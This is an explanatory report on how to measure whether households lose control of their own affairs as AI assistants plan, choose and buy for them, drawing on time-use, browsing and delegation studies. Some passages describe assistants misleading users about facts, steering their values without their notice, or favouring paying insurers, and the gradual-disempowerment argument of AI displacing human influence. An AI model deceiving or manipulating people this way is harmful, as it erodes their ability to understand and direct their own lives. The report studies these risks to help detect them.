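# Household Indicators of Eroding Human Agency under Pervasive AI Assistance

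## What it would mean for a household to lose control

Household indicators of eroding human agency are measurements of individual homes and the people in them that could show whether people are losing control of their own affairs as AI assistants take over more of their planning, choosing and paperwork. An AI assistant here is software that runs on a large language model, converses in ordinary language and increasingly performs tasks such as filling a shopping basket, comparing tariffs or sending an email. Writers on AI risk have discussed the loss of human control mainly in economies and governments. A single home is easier to observe, though it is less obvious what to look for.

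In a hypothetical household of two working parents and a fourteen-year-old, an AI assistant plans the week's meals and orders the groceries every Sunday. It compares home insurance policies and recommends a new insurer, and one parent taps "approve" on the train. It drafts messages to the school, the landlord, and a grandmother with whom things have been tense. The family is glad to have its Sunday afternoons back. What would show that they had lost control of their affairs rather than just saved effort?

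The assistant's log would be of little help in telling whether the parents had weighed each recommendation against what they wanted or had stopped reading the recommendations in January. It would hold the same orders and the same taps on "approve" either way. The two cases differ in things the log leaves out, such as whether either parent could say what the new policy excludes, or whether anyone in the house meant the message the grandmother received.

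### Agency and control

Human agency means a person's capacity to shape their own life by choosing and acting on their own aims. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), a test of how far chatbots support their users' agency, defines it as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment, but concedes that definitions remain contentious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds no consensus on what autonomy means when people work with AI. It splits autonomy into authenticity, which is having values and motives that are one's own, and agency in a narrower sense, which is the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. The definition used here includes both, because the aims must be the person's own. A family that efficiently pursues aims an assistant has planted in it therefore does not have agency in this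 sense.

Control can also be defined mathematically. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning by trial and reward, "empowerment" is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future states of its environment, which is roughly how much an observer could infer about what happens next from knowing what the agent did. If the family ends up with the same insurer whatever the parents reply, their replies carry no information about the outcome, and their empowerment over that decision is zero. However, the measure can overstate how much control someone has. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. That person's actions would have enormous effects, but the person would have little control over them without knowing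 what the buttons do.

This report therefore uses a second term, meaningful control, for the ability to understand, change, refuse or reverse a decision. Being asked for approval is not enough by itself. The parent on the train had an approval button, but whether they had meaningful control depends on other conditions, such as whether they could read the reasons for the recommendation and whether saying "no" would have had any effect. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), which surveys how research on human-computer interaction treats the self, makes a similar distinction between material autonomy (real decision-making authority and the practical capacity to exercise it) and perceived autonomy (the feeling of meaningful freedom). An approval button can make people feel free without giving them any material autonomy.

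A household can also lose control while keeping all its formal rights. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, another LessWrong essay, observes that when a central institution does things for people, they have less reason to understand how those things work or to use the power they have. The convenience leads them to lose that power in practice, even though they still hold it in principle. The essay is about institutions, but the parent on the train seems to be in much the same position.

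Control is awkward to measure because it is an ability, and people can have an ability without using it. Someone who accepts every suggestion from the assistant because the suggestions are good may still have full control. Counting refusals would miss that, so an observer has to find out what would happen if the person tried to refuse.

### From whole societies to single homes

A household-level indicator is a measure of one home or its members that an observer can track over time and compare with other homes. An aggregate statistic is a single figure for a whole population, such as average leisure time or labour's share of national income. Most thinking about how people might gradually lose control to AI has focused on things that aggregate statistics describe.

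Much of this discussion starts from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect human needs for long. If AI systems come to do the work and the thinking better and more cheaply, both safeguards weaken together. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens, and a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that does not. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money influences policy and policy shapes culture. Eventually people would be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system had schemed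 to bring this about. Output could keep growing throughout, so healthy averages would hide the loss.

One commenter on the forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* thought it more likely that power would concentrate in the hands of some humans, or of straightforwardly misaligned AIs, than that humanity would be completely disempowered. The difference matters less to a household, because a family that can no longer direct its own affairs is in much the same position whoever directs them.

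Kulveit and colleagues also propose ways to detect the process. For the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content created by humans, and how common and deep human-AI relationships are. For politics, they include the complexity of legislation, as a proxy for whether people can still understand it. They want similar metrics for narrower systems such as research and education, but they do not list households among them.

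This gap is surprising because, in the argument, consumer choice is one of the ways people are supposed to steer the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP in the United States, and a good part of it comes from decisions like the one about insurance. When the assistant picks the insurer and a parent taps the button, the national accounts record the premium as household spending, just as they would if the parent had spent an evening comparing policies. Only a measure taken inside the home could show that the choice had passed from the parent to the assistant.

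The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers whether losses of individual autonomy could accumulate until they affect society more broadly. It calls this possibility highly speculative and notes that empirical methods for detecting such aggregate effects are lacking. Household measures would not settle the question, but it is still worth knowing what happens to a family's control over its own affairs.

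### Losing control in a single situation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic and academic collaborators, defines disempowerment for a single person. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions do not fit their values. The word "situationally" means that the definition sets aside how much freedom or money someone has to begin with. A prisoner, a millionaire and a gravely ill patient have very different options, but any of them may understand their circumstances or be deceived about them, and may act from their own values or under manipulation.

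Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it actually shelters endangered species. It might instead describe the land accurately but pressure the person, without their noticing, into ranking economic need above a forest they care about. Or the person might keep accurate beliefs and their own values but, short of time, let the assistant write a public comment that fails to express their position.

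Each of these has a counterpart in the invented home. The parents wrongly believe the new policy covers flooding. The family used to care about cooking together, but after a year of plans optimised for cost and speed, they judge a dinner by cost and speed. The parents send the grandmother a message as drafted, and although it is smooth and reasonable, neither of them would have said it. Anthropic's own summary of the research describes real cases like this last one, in which users sent AI-drafted messages to family members or romantic interests and then regretted it.

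"Values" here means guiding principles that hold across situations, so switching to a new brand of pasta does not count. Deference is not in itself a loss of control, since children properly defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to let somebody else decide. A couple who let the assistant handle their insurance because they find insurance dull, and who get roughly the cover they would have wanted, have not lost control under this definition.

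A definition of losing control that depends on a person's values is hard to apply because somebody has to know what those values are. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually cannot observe them in a conversation transcript. A study of households could do slightly better, since a researcher could ask the parents in February what they want from an insurance policy and compare their answer with the policy they have in April. This comparison would work less well for messages to a grandmother.

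### When a lost skill matters

This definition concerns outcomes rather than capacities, which implies that people can lose a skill without losing power. Many will resist that conclusion. For example, someone who gains GPS and loses the ability to navigate by the stars has changed their behaviour but would not have lost power. Under this definition, deskilling is disempowering only where the missing skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, sensing what matters, or acting on it.

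The contrary view is that a skill matters because a household could use it to regain control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause civilisational catastrophe, distinguishes between humanity losing agency and losing it permanently. It gives effective human agency at time *t* a notional value between 0 and 1, and treats the probability of a permanent loss as a separate quantity. In its account, permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic means of restoring it, and dependence alone does not imply either.

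The distinction is useful for households too. One family might let the assistant choose its insurer but still be able to do the job itself in an evening. It has, in effect, delegated the decision temporarily. Another family might have forgotten how to choose, or its younger members might never have learned. That family must accept the assistant's choices even if the subscription becomes more expensive or the recommendations start to favour insurers who pay for placement. Both families may hold the same good policy today, so a definition based only on outcomes would rate them alike.

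*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two routes from the first family to the second. Repeated delegation can displace the practice needed to maintain a skill, or users can stop doing the reasoning needed to assess the system's output. The paper notes that the evidence so far does not establish that AI use causes a decline in critical thinking. The second route seems more serious for a household because its members lose the means of noticing that anything is wrong.

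GPS is also a relatively mild example. A driver whose GPS shows the wrong position usually finds out within minutes, because the road is not where it should be, and can fall back on signs or a passer-by. The driver still chooses the destination. A bad insurance policy may look good for years, until the household makes a claim. To spot the problem earlier, the household would have to read the policy closely enough to find the exclusion, and it has lost that skill. The skill is arguably integral to accurate perception, in which case Sharma and colleagues would count its loss as disempowering too.

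The two views differ less over insurance than over the stars. Their main disagreement is over a skill that everyone needs only when the assistant stops working. Such a skill hardly shows within a single conversation, the unit that Sharma and colleagues could observe. It probably does show over ten years of a family's life, so a household measure should track capacities as well as outcomes.

### Why heavy use proves little

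The easiest things to count are how many homes have an assistant, how many hours they spend with it, and how many tasks they give it. The main objection to relying on such figures comes from *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, which argues that many proposals for tracking disempowerment fail to separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone used AI to write all of their code, they would not necessarily have lost power in any important sense, and many people would consider it a good thing.

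Fieldwork supports this, at least by people's own accounts. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to their homes and offices. These users most often reported a stronger sense of agency. One of them, a parent in Singapore given the pseudonym Koh, had known nothing about support services for autism when his son needed them. With a chatbot's help, he learned enough to test the clinicians' expertise and said he no longer felt out of control, although a count of his chats would have shown growing reliance.

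The study is limited as evidence that AI empowers people in general. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot. The participants were all daily users, so the study leaves out people who tried an assistant and gave it up. Beacock and colleagues also warn that an increase in perceived agency may not lead to material effects or long-term capacity. But the objection to adoption figures requires only that heavy use could sometimes help, and Koh's case makes that credible.

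The LessWrong post suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, and looking for people who can no longer predict what a system will do or who approve its decisions without checking them. Kulveit and colleagues' open research questions include the underlying problem of how to distinguish AI that augments human capabilities from AI that displaces human influence.

Two households can use their assistants for the same number of hours and approve the same number of recommendations, yet differ in how much control they have. In one, the parents told the assistant that they had little savings and wanted a low excess (the part of a claim they would have to pay themselves), and they can explain why it chose their insurer. Last month they rejected a meal plan containing nuts, because their fourteen-year-old is allergic, and approved another. In the other, nobody knows what the excess is,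 and the family approved the meal plan and bought the nuts despite the same allergy. A measure of control is useful to the extent that it distinguishes between these two households, so hours of use and approval counts are not enough.

A household can lose control in one part of its life while gaining it in another, so a single score for the whole home may hide the loss. A drop in how often a household checks the AI's work during the first months might be a sensible adjustment to a reliable tool or the start of a lasting loss of control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how hard the two are to tell apart. Measuring the same household repeatedly helps, but it takes time.

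The candidates for the test, with the question that each could help to answer, are these:

- Time use: when the assistant frees an hour, do the people in the home decide what fills it?
- Delegation rate, the share of a defined set of decisions that an AI system makes or effectively settles: which choices has the family handed over, and how much do they matter to it?
- Checking: do people notice and reject the assistant's mistakes?
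- Unaided performance: how well could they manage if the assistant were unavailable tomorrow?
- Contestability: when an automated system decides something about the family, can its members find out, object and obtain a correction?
- Control within the home: whose aims does the assistant serve, given that Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, showed in simulations that helping one person can erode a bystander's agency?
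- Self-reports and conversation records: do people feel in charge of their affairs, and do their exchanges with the assistant bear them out?

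## How households spend their time

An AI assistant that takes over a family's shopping and paperwork changes how family members spend their days. Researchers can observe this change through diaries, in which people report what they did the day before, or by recording activity on home computers. The two methods have produced findings about AI that seem at first to conflict. Computer records show more leisure after people start using a chatbot, while diaries show less leisure among people whose jobs AI affects most.

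### Diaries and browsing logs

In the American Time Use Survey, which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics runs every year, an interviewer calls one person aged 15 or over from a household and asks them to go through all 24 hours of the previous day, activity by activity, including where they were and who was with them. Each activity receives one of more than 400 codes. The Bureau discards a diary if it has fewer than five activities or more than three hours that the person cannot or will not describe.

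The survey interviews one person per household, once. Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), who use these diaries to study working hours in *AI and the Extended Workday*, point out that the survey does not link members of the same household. If the interviewer reached the parent who never handles the groceries, the diary would not record the meal plan or the order. The survey can show whether Americans spend less time shopping in 2027 than in 2022, but not whether a particular family does.

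Browsing logs can track a household's web use for years. Comscore, a company that measures online audiences, offers households incentives such as free software to install a program on their computer that records the address, time and length of each website visit. Researchers can therefore compare the same household before and after it starts using AI, without relying on anyone's memory. However, the log does not show who was at the keyboard or what the family did away from that computer.

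Logs can also mislead when AI adds to the activity they record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined software developers at a company that had told staff to double their output. After the developers adopted AI, the share of their recorded activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%, and the time between the first and last recorded events of the day grew by about 40 minutes. According to the paper, these figures overstate any change in working hours because every extra piece of code leaves another timestamp.

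Browsing logs could also misrepresent how households spend their time once assistants act by themselves. If an assistant filled a basket in the family's browser at two in the morning, the log would show shopping while everyone was asleep. Comscore tries to filter out visits by software, but if the filter worked, the log would omit the shopping altogether.

### More leisure on home computers

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) is the largest study of AI and household time so far. It uses Comscore data on more than 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its main estimates compare browsing in 2024 with 2022 for 42,886 of these households.

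They first had a language model sort about 160,000 websites by purpose. "Productive" sites were for things like education, job search, shopping, health and civic activities, and "leisure" sites were for games, social life and entertainment. Google and Amazon counted as productive, Facebook as leisure, and YouTube as mixed. A household counted as having adopted ChatGPT if anyone had opened it on the home computer at least once, and 16% of households had done so by the end of 2024.

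Blank and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's effect using an instrument, which is something that makes adoption more likely but should affect the outcome only through adoption. Comparing adopters with everyone else would not isolate that effect, because other events can change both adoption and how people spend their time. For example, losing a job may lead someone to start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also to spend more time on job sites.

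Their instrument was how useful ChatGPT would probably be to a household, based on its browsing in 2021. For each website, a language model listed five main activities and judged whether ChatGPT could do or help with each. Wikipedia scored five out of five and Facebook scored zero. A household's exposure was the share of its browsing time that went to sites scoring four or five. ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so households could not have chosen those sites in response to it.

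Blank and colleagues measured exposure on a logarithmic scale. For each additional unit of exposure, households were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by 2.9 log points more. If the extra adoption accounts for all of the extra leisure browsing, then adopting ChatGPT raises leisure browsing by 2.9 divided by 0.019, or roughly 150 log points.

A log point is one hundredth of a unit of natural logarithm. A change of three log points is almost the same as 3%, but the two measures diverge as changes get larger. An increase of 150 log points multiplies the original amount by *e* to the power of 1.5, so the estimate is that adopting ChatGPT made time spent on leisure browsing about 4.5 times as long. Leisure's share of browsing rose by about 30 percentage points, while time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, did not change detectably.

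Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT sped up household tasks and that people spent the saved time on leisure. To check this, they looked at what else households did online in the half-hours when they used ChatGPT. About 80% of browsing time in those periods went to productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than in comparable browsing by households that never used ChatGPT. People apparently used it for homework and job applications rather than mainly for entertainment.

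### How far the estimate can be trusted

The data leave out phones and everything that happens offline. This omission is especially important because the estimates also imply that total browsing time on the home computer rose to about three and a half times its earlier level. Time on productive sites had not fallen, so the added leisure browsing must have replaced activities that were not recorded. A household might have moved its scrolling from a phone to a laptop, spent less time cooking, or slept less. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, and ChatGPT would have freed time in only some of them.

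The estimates are also imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing from about 10% more to 18 times as much. For productive browsing, the interval is from a fall of nearly two thirds to almost a tripling. "Unchanged" therefore means that the study could not detect a change in productive browsing, which could still have fallen substantially.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not describe the average adopter. An instrument identifies the effect only on households whose decision it altered, which economists call a local average treatment effect. Here, those households took up ChatGPT because their earlier browsing suited it, and Blank and colleagues acknowledge that these households probably gained more than others. A typical adopter's leisure is unlikely to have more than quadrupled, given that ChatGPT took up only 0.4% of all browsing time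 at the end of 2024.

The instrument could also fail because many of the most exposed sites in 2021 were for schoolwork. A teenager who did a lot of homework on the family computer that year might have had more time for games by 2024 with or without ChatGPT. Blank and colleagues partly guard against this by comparing households of similar income, age and region, and by adjusting for broad types of browsing. They also found no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring but does not rule out a later change.

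The most widely quoted result, that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, depends on further assumptions. Browsing logs show how long people spent on a task but not how much they got done, so Blank and colleagues inferred efficiency from a model of how households divide their time. They used rainfall to estimate what people do with extra time online. When rain kept people in and total browsing rose by 10%, productive browsing rose by about 9% and leisure browsing by about 14%.

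On this pattern, a rise of 151 log points in leisure browsing should have come with a rise of about 102 in productive browsing, but the actual rise was about one. In the model, greater efficiency accounts for the missing 101 log points, which is a gain of 176% (e^1.01 ≈ 2.76). This assumes that ChatGPT made leisure no more efficient. If it did make leisure more efficient, the gain is smaller, by an amount that depends on how quickly people tire of additional time on an activity. The gain ranges from 1% to 176% across the values that Blank and colleagues consider possible.

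These percentages are "scaled" gains, which means the model multiplies the logarithm of efficiency by a number below one, about 0.16 at the midpoint of the assumptions. Without this scaling, productive tasks would be about 32 times as efficient at the bottom of the preferred range and over 500 times as efficient at the top. Gains that large across all household browsing are not believable for the ChatGPT of 2024, which suggests that the estimates include something other than efficiency.

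The finding that depends least on assumptions is much smaller. Households with exposure one standard deviation higher increased their leisure browsing by about 4% more than others between 2022 and 2024. This is decent evidence that something changed in homes where ChatGPT was likely to be useful. It is only limited evidence about homes in late 2026, because an assistant can now place an order itself, while the households in the study mostly had to type a question and act on the answer.

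### Longer hours in exposed jobs

Jiang and colleagues used time diaries from 2004 to 2023 to study people whose jobs involve tasks that AI can do or help with. They compared how working hours changed between 2022 and 2023 in occupations with more and less exposure to generative AI. Being in an occupation three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking, rather than a quarter of the way up, was associated with 3.75 more hours of work and 3.85 fewer hours of leisure a week. The average person in their data worked about 35 hours a week and had about 55 hours of leisure, which includes any eating, sleeping and personal care beyond seven hours a day.

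Over the full two decades, the same increase in exposure, measured using AI patents, was associated with 2.25 more hours of work. Among people in the same occupation, the difference was about half as large. The lost leisure was mostly time away from screens, such as relaxing, socialising and travelling, while screen time barely changed.

These diaries contain no question about AI, so Jiang and colleagues know each respondent's job but not whether the respondent had ever used a chatbot. They also have only one year of diaries from after ChatGPT's release, kept by different people than the previous year's, so other causes could have contributed to the longer hours in exposed occupations in 2023. They did adjust for changes within each industry and state, and they found no sign that people were working longer because coworkers had lost their jobs.

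A survey in South Korea points the other way. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 workers in the early summer of 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. The time they saved had almost no correlation with how much more they produced, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. Workers estimated the savings themselves, and such estimates are easy to get wrong. But diaries could miss this kind of leisure, since someone who finishes a report early and sits idle at their desk for twenty minutes will probably tell an interviewer that they were working.

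The American studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because one covers browsing on home computers and the other covers people in jobs exposed to AI. A parent could finish the family's paperwork faster while working longer for an employer. Less time with friends and more time on a laptop would also fit both sets of results, but no data set follows the same people both at home and at work, so this is a guess.

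In the study by Jiang and colleagues, working hours lengthened most where workers had little bargaining power, or where their employers faced strong competition and passed the gains on to customers. This finding about who benefited may be the most relevant part of the study for a household's control over its affairs, because a family does not necessarily get to decide what to do with an hour that an assistant saves.

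### Freedom or withdrawal

Suppose an AI assistant frees two hours for a family every Sunday, and they spend the time watching films. This could mean that they have more freedom, or that they are withdrawing from running their own lives.

Handing chores to AI arguably gives households more freedom, because hardly anyone compares insurance policies for pleasure. The rainfall estimates suggest that when people have more time online, they spend a disproportionate share of it on leisure, as if they were already doing about as much productive browsing as they wanted. A couple who hand over a dull task and watch a film together are acting on their own aims. Most economists would add that people's choices are the best available evidence of what makes them better off, and Blank and colleagues treat the extra leisure as a gain in welfare.

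The case for withdrawal starts from the range of activities in the "productive" category, which includes paying bills and buying detergent, but also looking for work, learning, finding out about an illness and taking part in civic life. People often work out what they want while doing these things. An evening spent on insurance policies is tedious, but the parents learn what the excess is and that they care about flooding. If they watch a film instead, they know less about their own affairs. In *AI's big productivity boost?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a fellow, Blank gives a "glass-half-empty" view of the results, which is that people do not seem to be using the time to develop new skills.

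So far the data only weakly support the withdrawal reading. In the browsing study, adopting ChatGPT reduced the share of time spent on search engines by about 18 percentage points and on news sites by about 4, and increased the share spent on games by about 10. The shares for education, personal finance and job search did not clearly change. Among the remaining uses of time in their diaries, Jiang and colleagues found a clear relationship with AI exposure only for civic activities, such as volunteering and going to a club or church. People in more exposed jobs spent more time on these activities, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were drawing people away from public life, although most of those diaries date from before ChatGPT.

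Counting minutes cannot settle the disagreement, because parents who could go back to choosing their own insurance tomorrow and parents who have forgotten how may spend the freed time the same way, such as watching a film. Nor does it show whether parents spent their leisure as they intended. A parent who meant to take their fourteen-year-old swimming but spent the hour scrolling through a feed has gained an hour of leisure on either measure.

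### The AI questions planned for 2027

Better data may be coming. In July 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) proposed adding questions about AI to the American Time Use Survey for two years from January 2027. The notice, which the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *Comment on changes to American Time Use Survey* (2026) quotes at length, argues that no federal survey currently links people's use of AI to a detailed record of what they do all day. The questions have four aims:

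- to find out whether people have used AI tools;
- to identify the tasks they use them for;
- to show how use varies across demographic and occupational groups;
- to relate use to time spent on work, education, household production and leisure.

The Bureau accepted comments until 8 September. It also needs clearance from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal surveys. FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026) reported in July that the Bureau was still seeking clearance. No notice of a formal submission or approval had surfaced by early December. The Department of Labor (2023) published the submission notice for an earlier set of questions, on leave and flexible work in 2024, in mid-October 2023, so the AI questions may be running late.

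If the questions go ahead, they will fix the main weakness in the work of Jiang and colleagues, who had to infer AI use from people's occupations. Researchers could compare the days of people who use AI for household tasks with those of similar people who do not. The comparison would still have no baseline, because the questions would begin more than four years after ChatGPT's release. The older diaries also have a gap from 30 September to 11 November 2025, because interviewers made no calls while the government was closed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Federal Government Shutdown*.

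None of the four aims concerns control. The questions could show that a parent used AI for shopping, but not whether the parent chose the groceries, understood the choice or could have changed it. They also would not capture AI use by anyone else in the home. A father might truthfully answer that he does not use AI even though his wife's AI assistant plans everything he eats.

A larger sample would not fix this omission, which comes from the choice of questions. There is a precedent for better ones, since the 2024 questions covered workers' control over their own schedules, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A government survey that includes questions about people's control over their shifts could presumably include questions about their control over their shopping. Space is limited, however, as the 2024 questions took about five minutes per person.

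### What "shopping, 10 minutes" leaves out

A diary entry that reads "shopping, 10 minutes" could describe very different events. A "who decided" column would separate them, as in these invented examples:

| Diary entry | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping, 10 minutes | A parent planned the meals and had the assistant find the items | The parent |
| Shopping, 10 minutes | The assistant offered three baskets and a parent picked one | The parent, from the assistant's options |
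| Shopping, 10 minutes | The assistant filled the basket and a parent tapped "approve" | The assistant, with approval |
| No entry | The assistant reordered last week's groceries overnight | The assistant alone |

The last row is the hardest to measure with time diaries. A task the family has handed over completely takes none of its time, so it does not appear in the diary. As assistants become more capable, the most delegated household tasks will drop out, and an analyst will see only that people spend less time shopping. To catch these cases, an interviewer would have to ask a separate question at the end, such as whether an AI system bought, booked, sent or changed anything for the household yesterday, though the respondent might not know.

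Interviewers already ask where people were and who was with them, so they could also ask who made a decision. The answers would be less reliable than those about location, because someone who tapped "approve" may sincerely believe that they chose the groceries. Interviewers could follow up by asking whether the person changed anything in the basket or considered an alternative. A single "no" would not prove that the person lacked control, but a pattern of such answers could help researchers decide what to investigate further.

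The column would work best for groceries, which most families buy often. A household might change its insurer once a year, and a one-day diary would almost certainly miss the change. To capture rare but important decisions, researchers would need to list the decisions a household faces over a year and record who made each one.

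## How many decisions are handed over

For the two working parents and their fourteen-year-old, such a list might include a hundred decisions a month, ranging from what milk to buy to whether to change insurer. The household's delegation rate is the share of decisions in a stated category that the assistant made or effectively settled. If the assistant settled 30 of 40 grocery purchases, the rate for that category is 75%.

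The researcher has to state the category because the rate depends on what counts as one decision. A weekly shop could be one decision or forty. If the assistant replaced one weekly order with a small order every night, counting orders would multiply its decisions by seven, although the family was deciding as much as before. Fixing the list of decisions in advance avoids this, since "what to buy this week" stays one decision however many orders it takes. The list also has to include decisions that never reached the assistant. These are missing from its log, so a rate calculated from the log alone would be too high.

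"Effectively settled" is harder to define, because a parent who taps "approve" has formally made the decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines AI delegation as adopting an AI system's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little independent verification, little comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Under this definition, asking the assistant what an insurance excess is would not count, but buying a policy because the assistant put it first probably would.

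A researcher could apply this test by asking the parent whether they had looked at any other policy. But this makes poor checking part of the definition of delegation. If the rate went up, the family might have handed over more decisions, or handed over the same number and stopped reading the recommendations. It seems better to record who picked the option and to measure separately what anyone did to check it.

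### The four stages of a decision

Choosing an insurer involves several jobs, and a family can hand over some of them and keep the rest. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens drew up a widely used division in 2000, which Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, take up in their work on delegation. It separates acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying that decision out. In a home, these are gathering, weighing, choosing and acting. An invented month shows how much the stage matters:

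| Decision | Gathering | Weighing | Choosing | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home insurance | Assistant | Assistant | Parent | Assistant |
| Dentist's appointment | Assistant | Parent | Parent | Assistant |
| School shoes | Parent | Parent | Parent | Assistant |
| Weekly groceries | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Share handed over | 75% | 50% | 25% | 100% |

This family's delegation rate is 25% for making the final choice and 100% for carrying it out. The higher rate is probably less worrying, because a parent who has picked the shoes loses little by letting software place the order. The 25% is less reassuring than it looks, because it counts the insurer as the parent's choice even though the parent never saw the insurers the assistant had left out.

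Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures something close to a delegation rate by stage, though in software work rather than in homes. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's assistant Claude that writes and runs computer programs. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, attributed each one to the user or to Claude, and separated planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, so the delegation rate was roughly 30% for planning and 80% for execution.

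A researcher could do the same with a household's exchanges, if the family agreed. Deciding what to eat this week would be planning, and choosing a brand of rice would be execution. But this distinction is less useful at home than in programming. Deciding whether to invite the grandmother for Christmas is planning and wording the invitation is execution, though the wording may matter more if things in the family have been tense.

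### Routine and weighty decisions

A plain count of the decisions handed over gives the choice of milk the same weight as the choice of insurer. Suppose a household makes 100 decisions a month, 80 routine and 20 weighty. In January the assistant settles 20 routine decisions and 8 weighty ones. By June it settles 50 routine decisions and 4 weighty ones, so the count rises from 28 to 54 even though the number of weighty decisions handed over has halved.

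| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Routine decisions delegated, out of 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Weighty decisions delegated, out of 20 | 8 | 4 |
| Raw delegation rate | 28% | 54% |
| Rate with weighty decisions counted tenfold | 36% | 32% |

The last row counts each weighty decision as ten, for a total of 80 + 200 = 280. Delegated decisions make up 20 + 80 = 100 of that total in January (36%) and 50 + 40 = 90 in June (32%), so the weighted rate has fallen even though the raw rate has almost doubled.

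Whether the overall delegation rate rose or fell between the two months depends on how much a weighty decision counts. The rate stays the same if a weighty decision counts for 7.5 routine ones, falls if it counts for more, and rises if it counts for less. The data can't determine the right weight, so a researcher who picks it after seeing the numbers can get either answer. Reporting the categories separately avoids the problem. Routine delegation rose from 25% to 63%, and weighty delegation fell from 40% to 20%, which suggests that the family handed over more of its chores and took back some of its larger choices.

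Someone still has to decide which decisions are weighty. Dinner is routine in most homes but not in one where a child has a nut allergy. The obvious approach is to ask the family how much it would bother them if somebody else made each decision, or made it badly. The researcher would need to ask at the start and then keep the answers fixed. If the family came to care less about cooking together and the researcher updated the weights to match, the weighted rate would fall just as the family gave up something that had mattered to them.

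### What Anthropic's usage figures count

Since 2025 Anthropic has published figures on delegation in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For each edition, a Claude model sorts a large sample of conversations, recently a million from the consumer service Claude.ai, into five types. In a "directive" conversation, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with minimal back-and-forth. In a "feedback loop", the user mostly reports back on how the task is going. Anthropic classes these two types as automation and the other three as augmentation: learning about a topic, working on a task together in several rounds, and asking for comments on one's own work.

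Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that directive conversations had jumped from 27% to 39% in about eight months, and that automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Three months later, as Anthropic (2026) reported, much of the change had gone into reverse:

| Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
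| Directive | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| All automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| All augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |

In February 2026 Anthropic recorded another slight increase in augmentation, to 53% according to the trade publication PPC Land.

Much of the sharp rise and fall in automation during 2025 may come from changes in the classifier. Anthropic used a newer Claude model to classify conversations in August than it had in March, and when Appel and colleagues ran the August conversations through the older one, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. The switch may therefore explain about half of the apparent rise since January. Anthropic changed the classifier again for November, when automation fell by four points, the same amount as the earlier switch had moved it. Anthropic describes such effects as modest, but a modest effect could account for a fall of that size. Directive use does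 seem to have grown over 2025 as a whole, but it is less clear whether it peaked in August.

Even with a perfect classifier, the directive share would not measure the proportion of decisions people delegate, because it is a share of conversations, and a conversation may contain ten decisions or none. A family that consults Claude once a month, always telling it to do something, has a directive share of 100% while making nearly all of its own decisions. A directive conversation may also delegate very little. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which involves little back-and-forth but leaves Claude almost nothing to decide.

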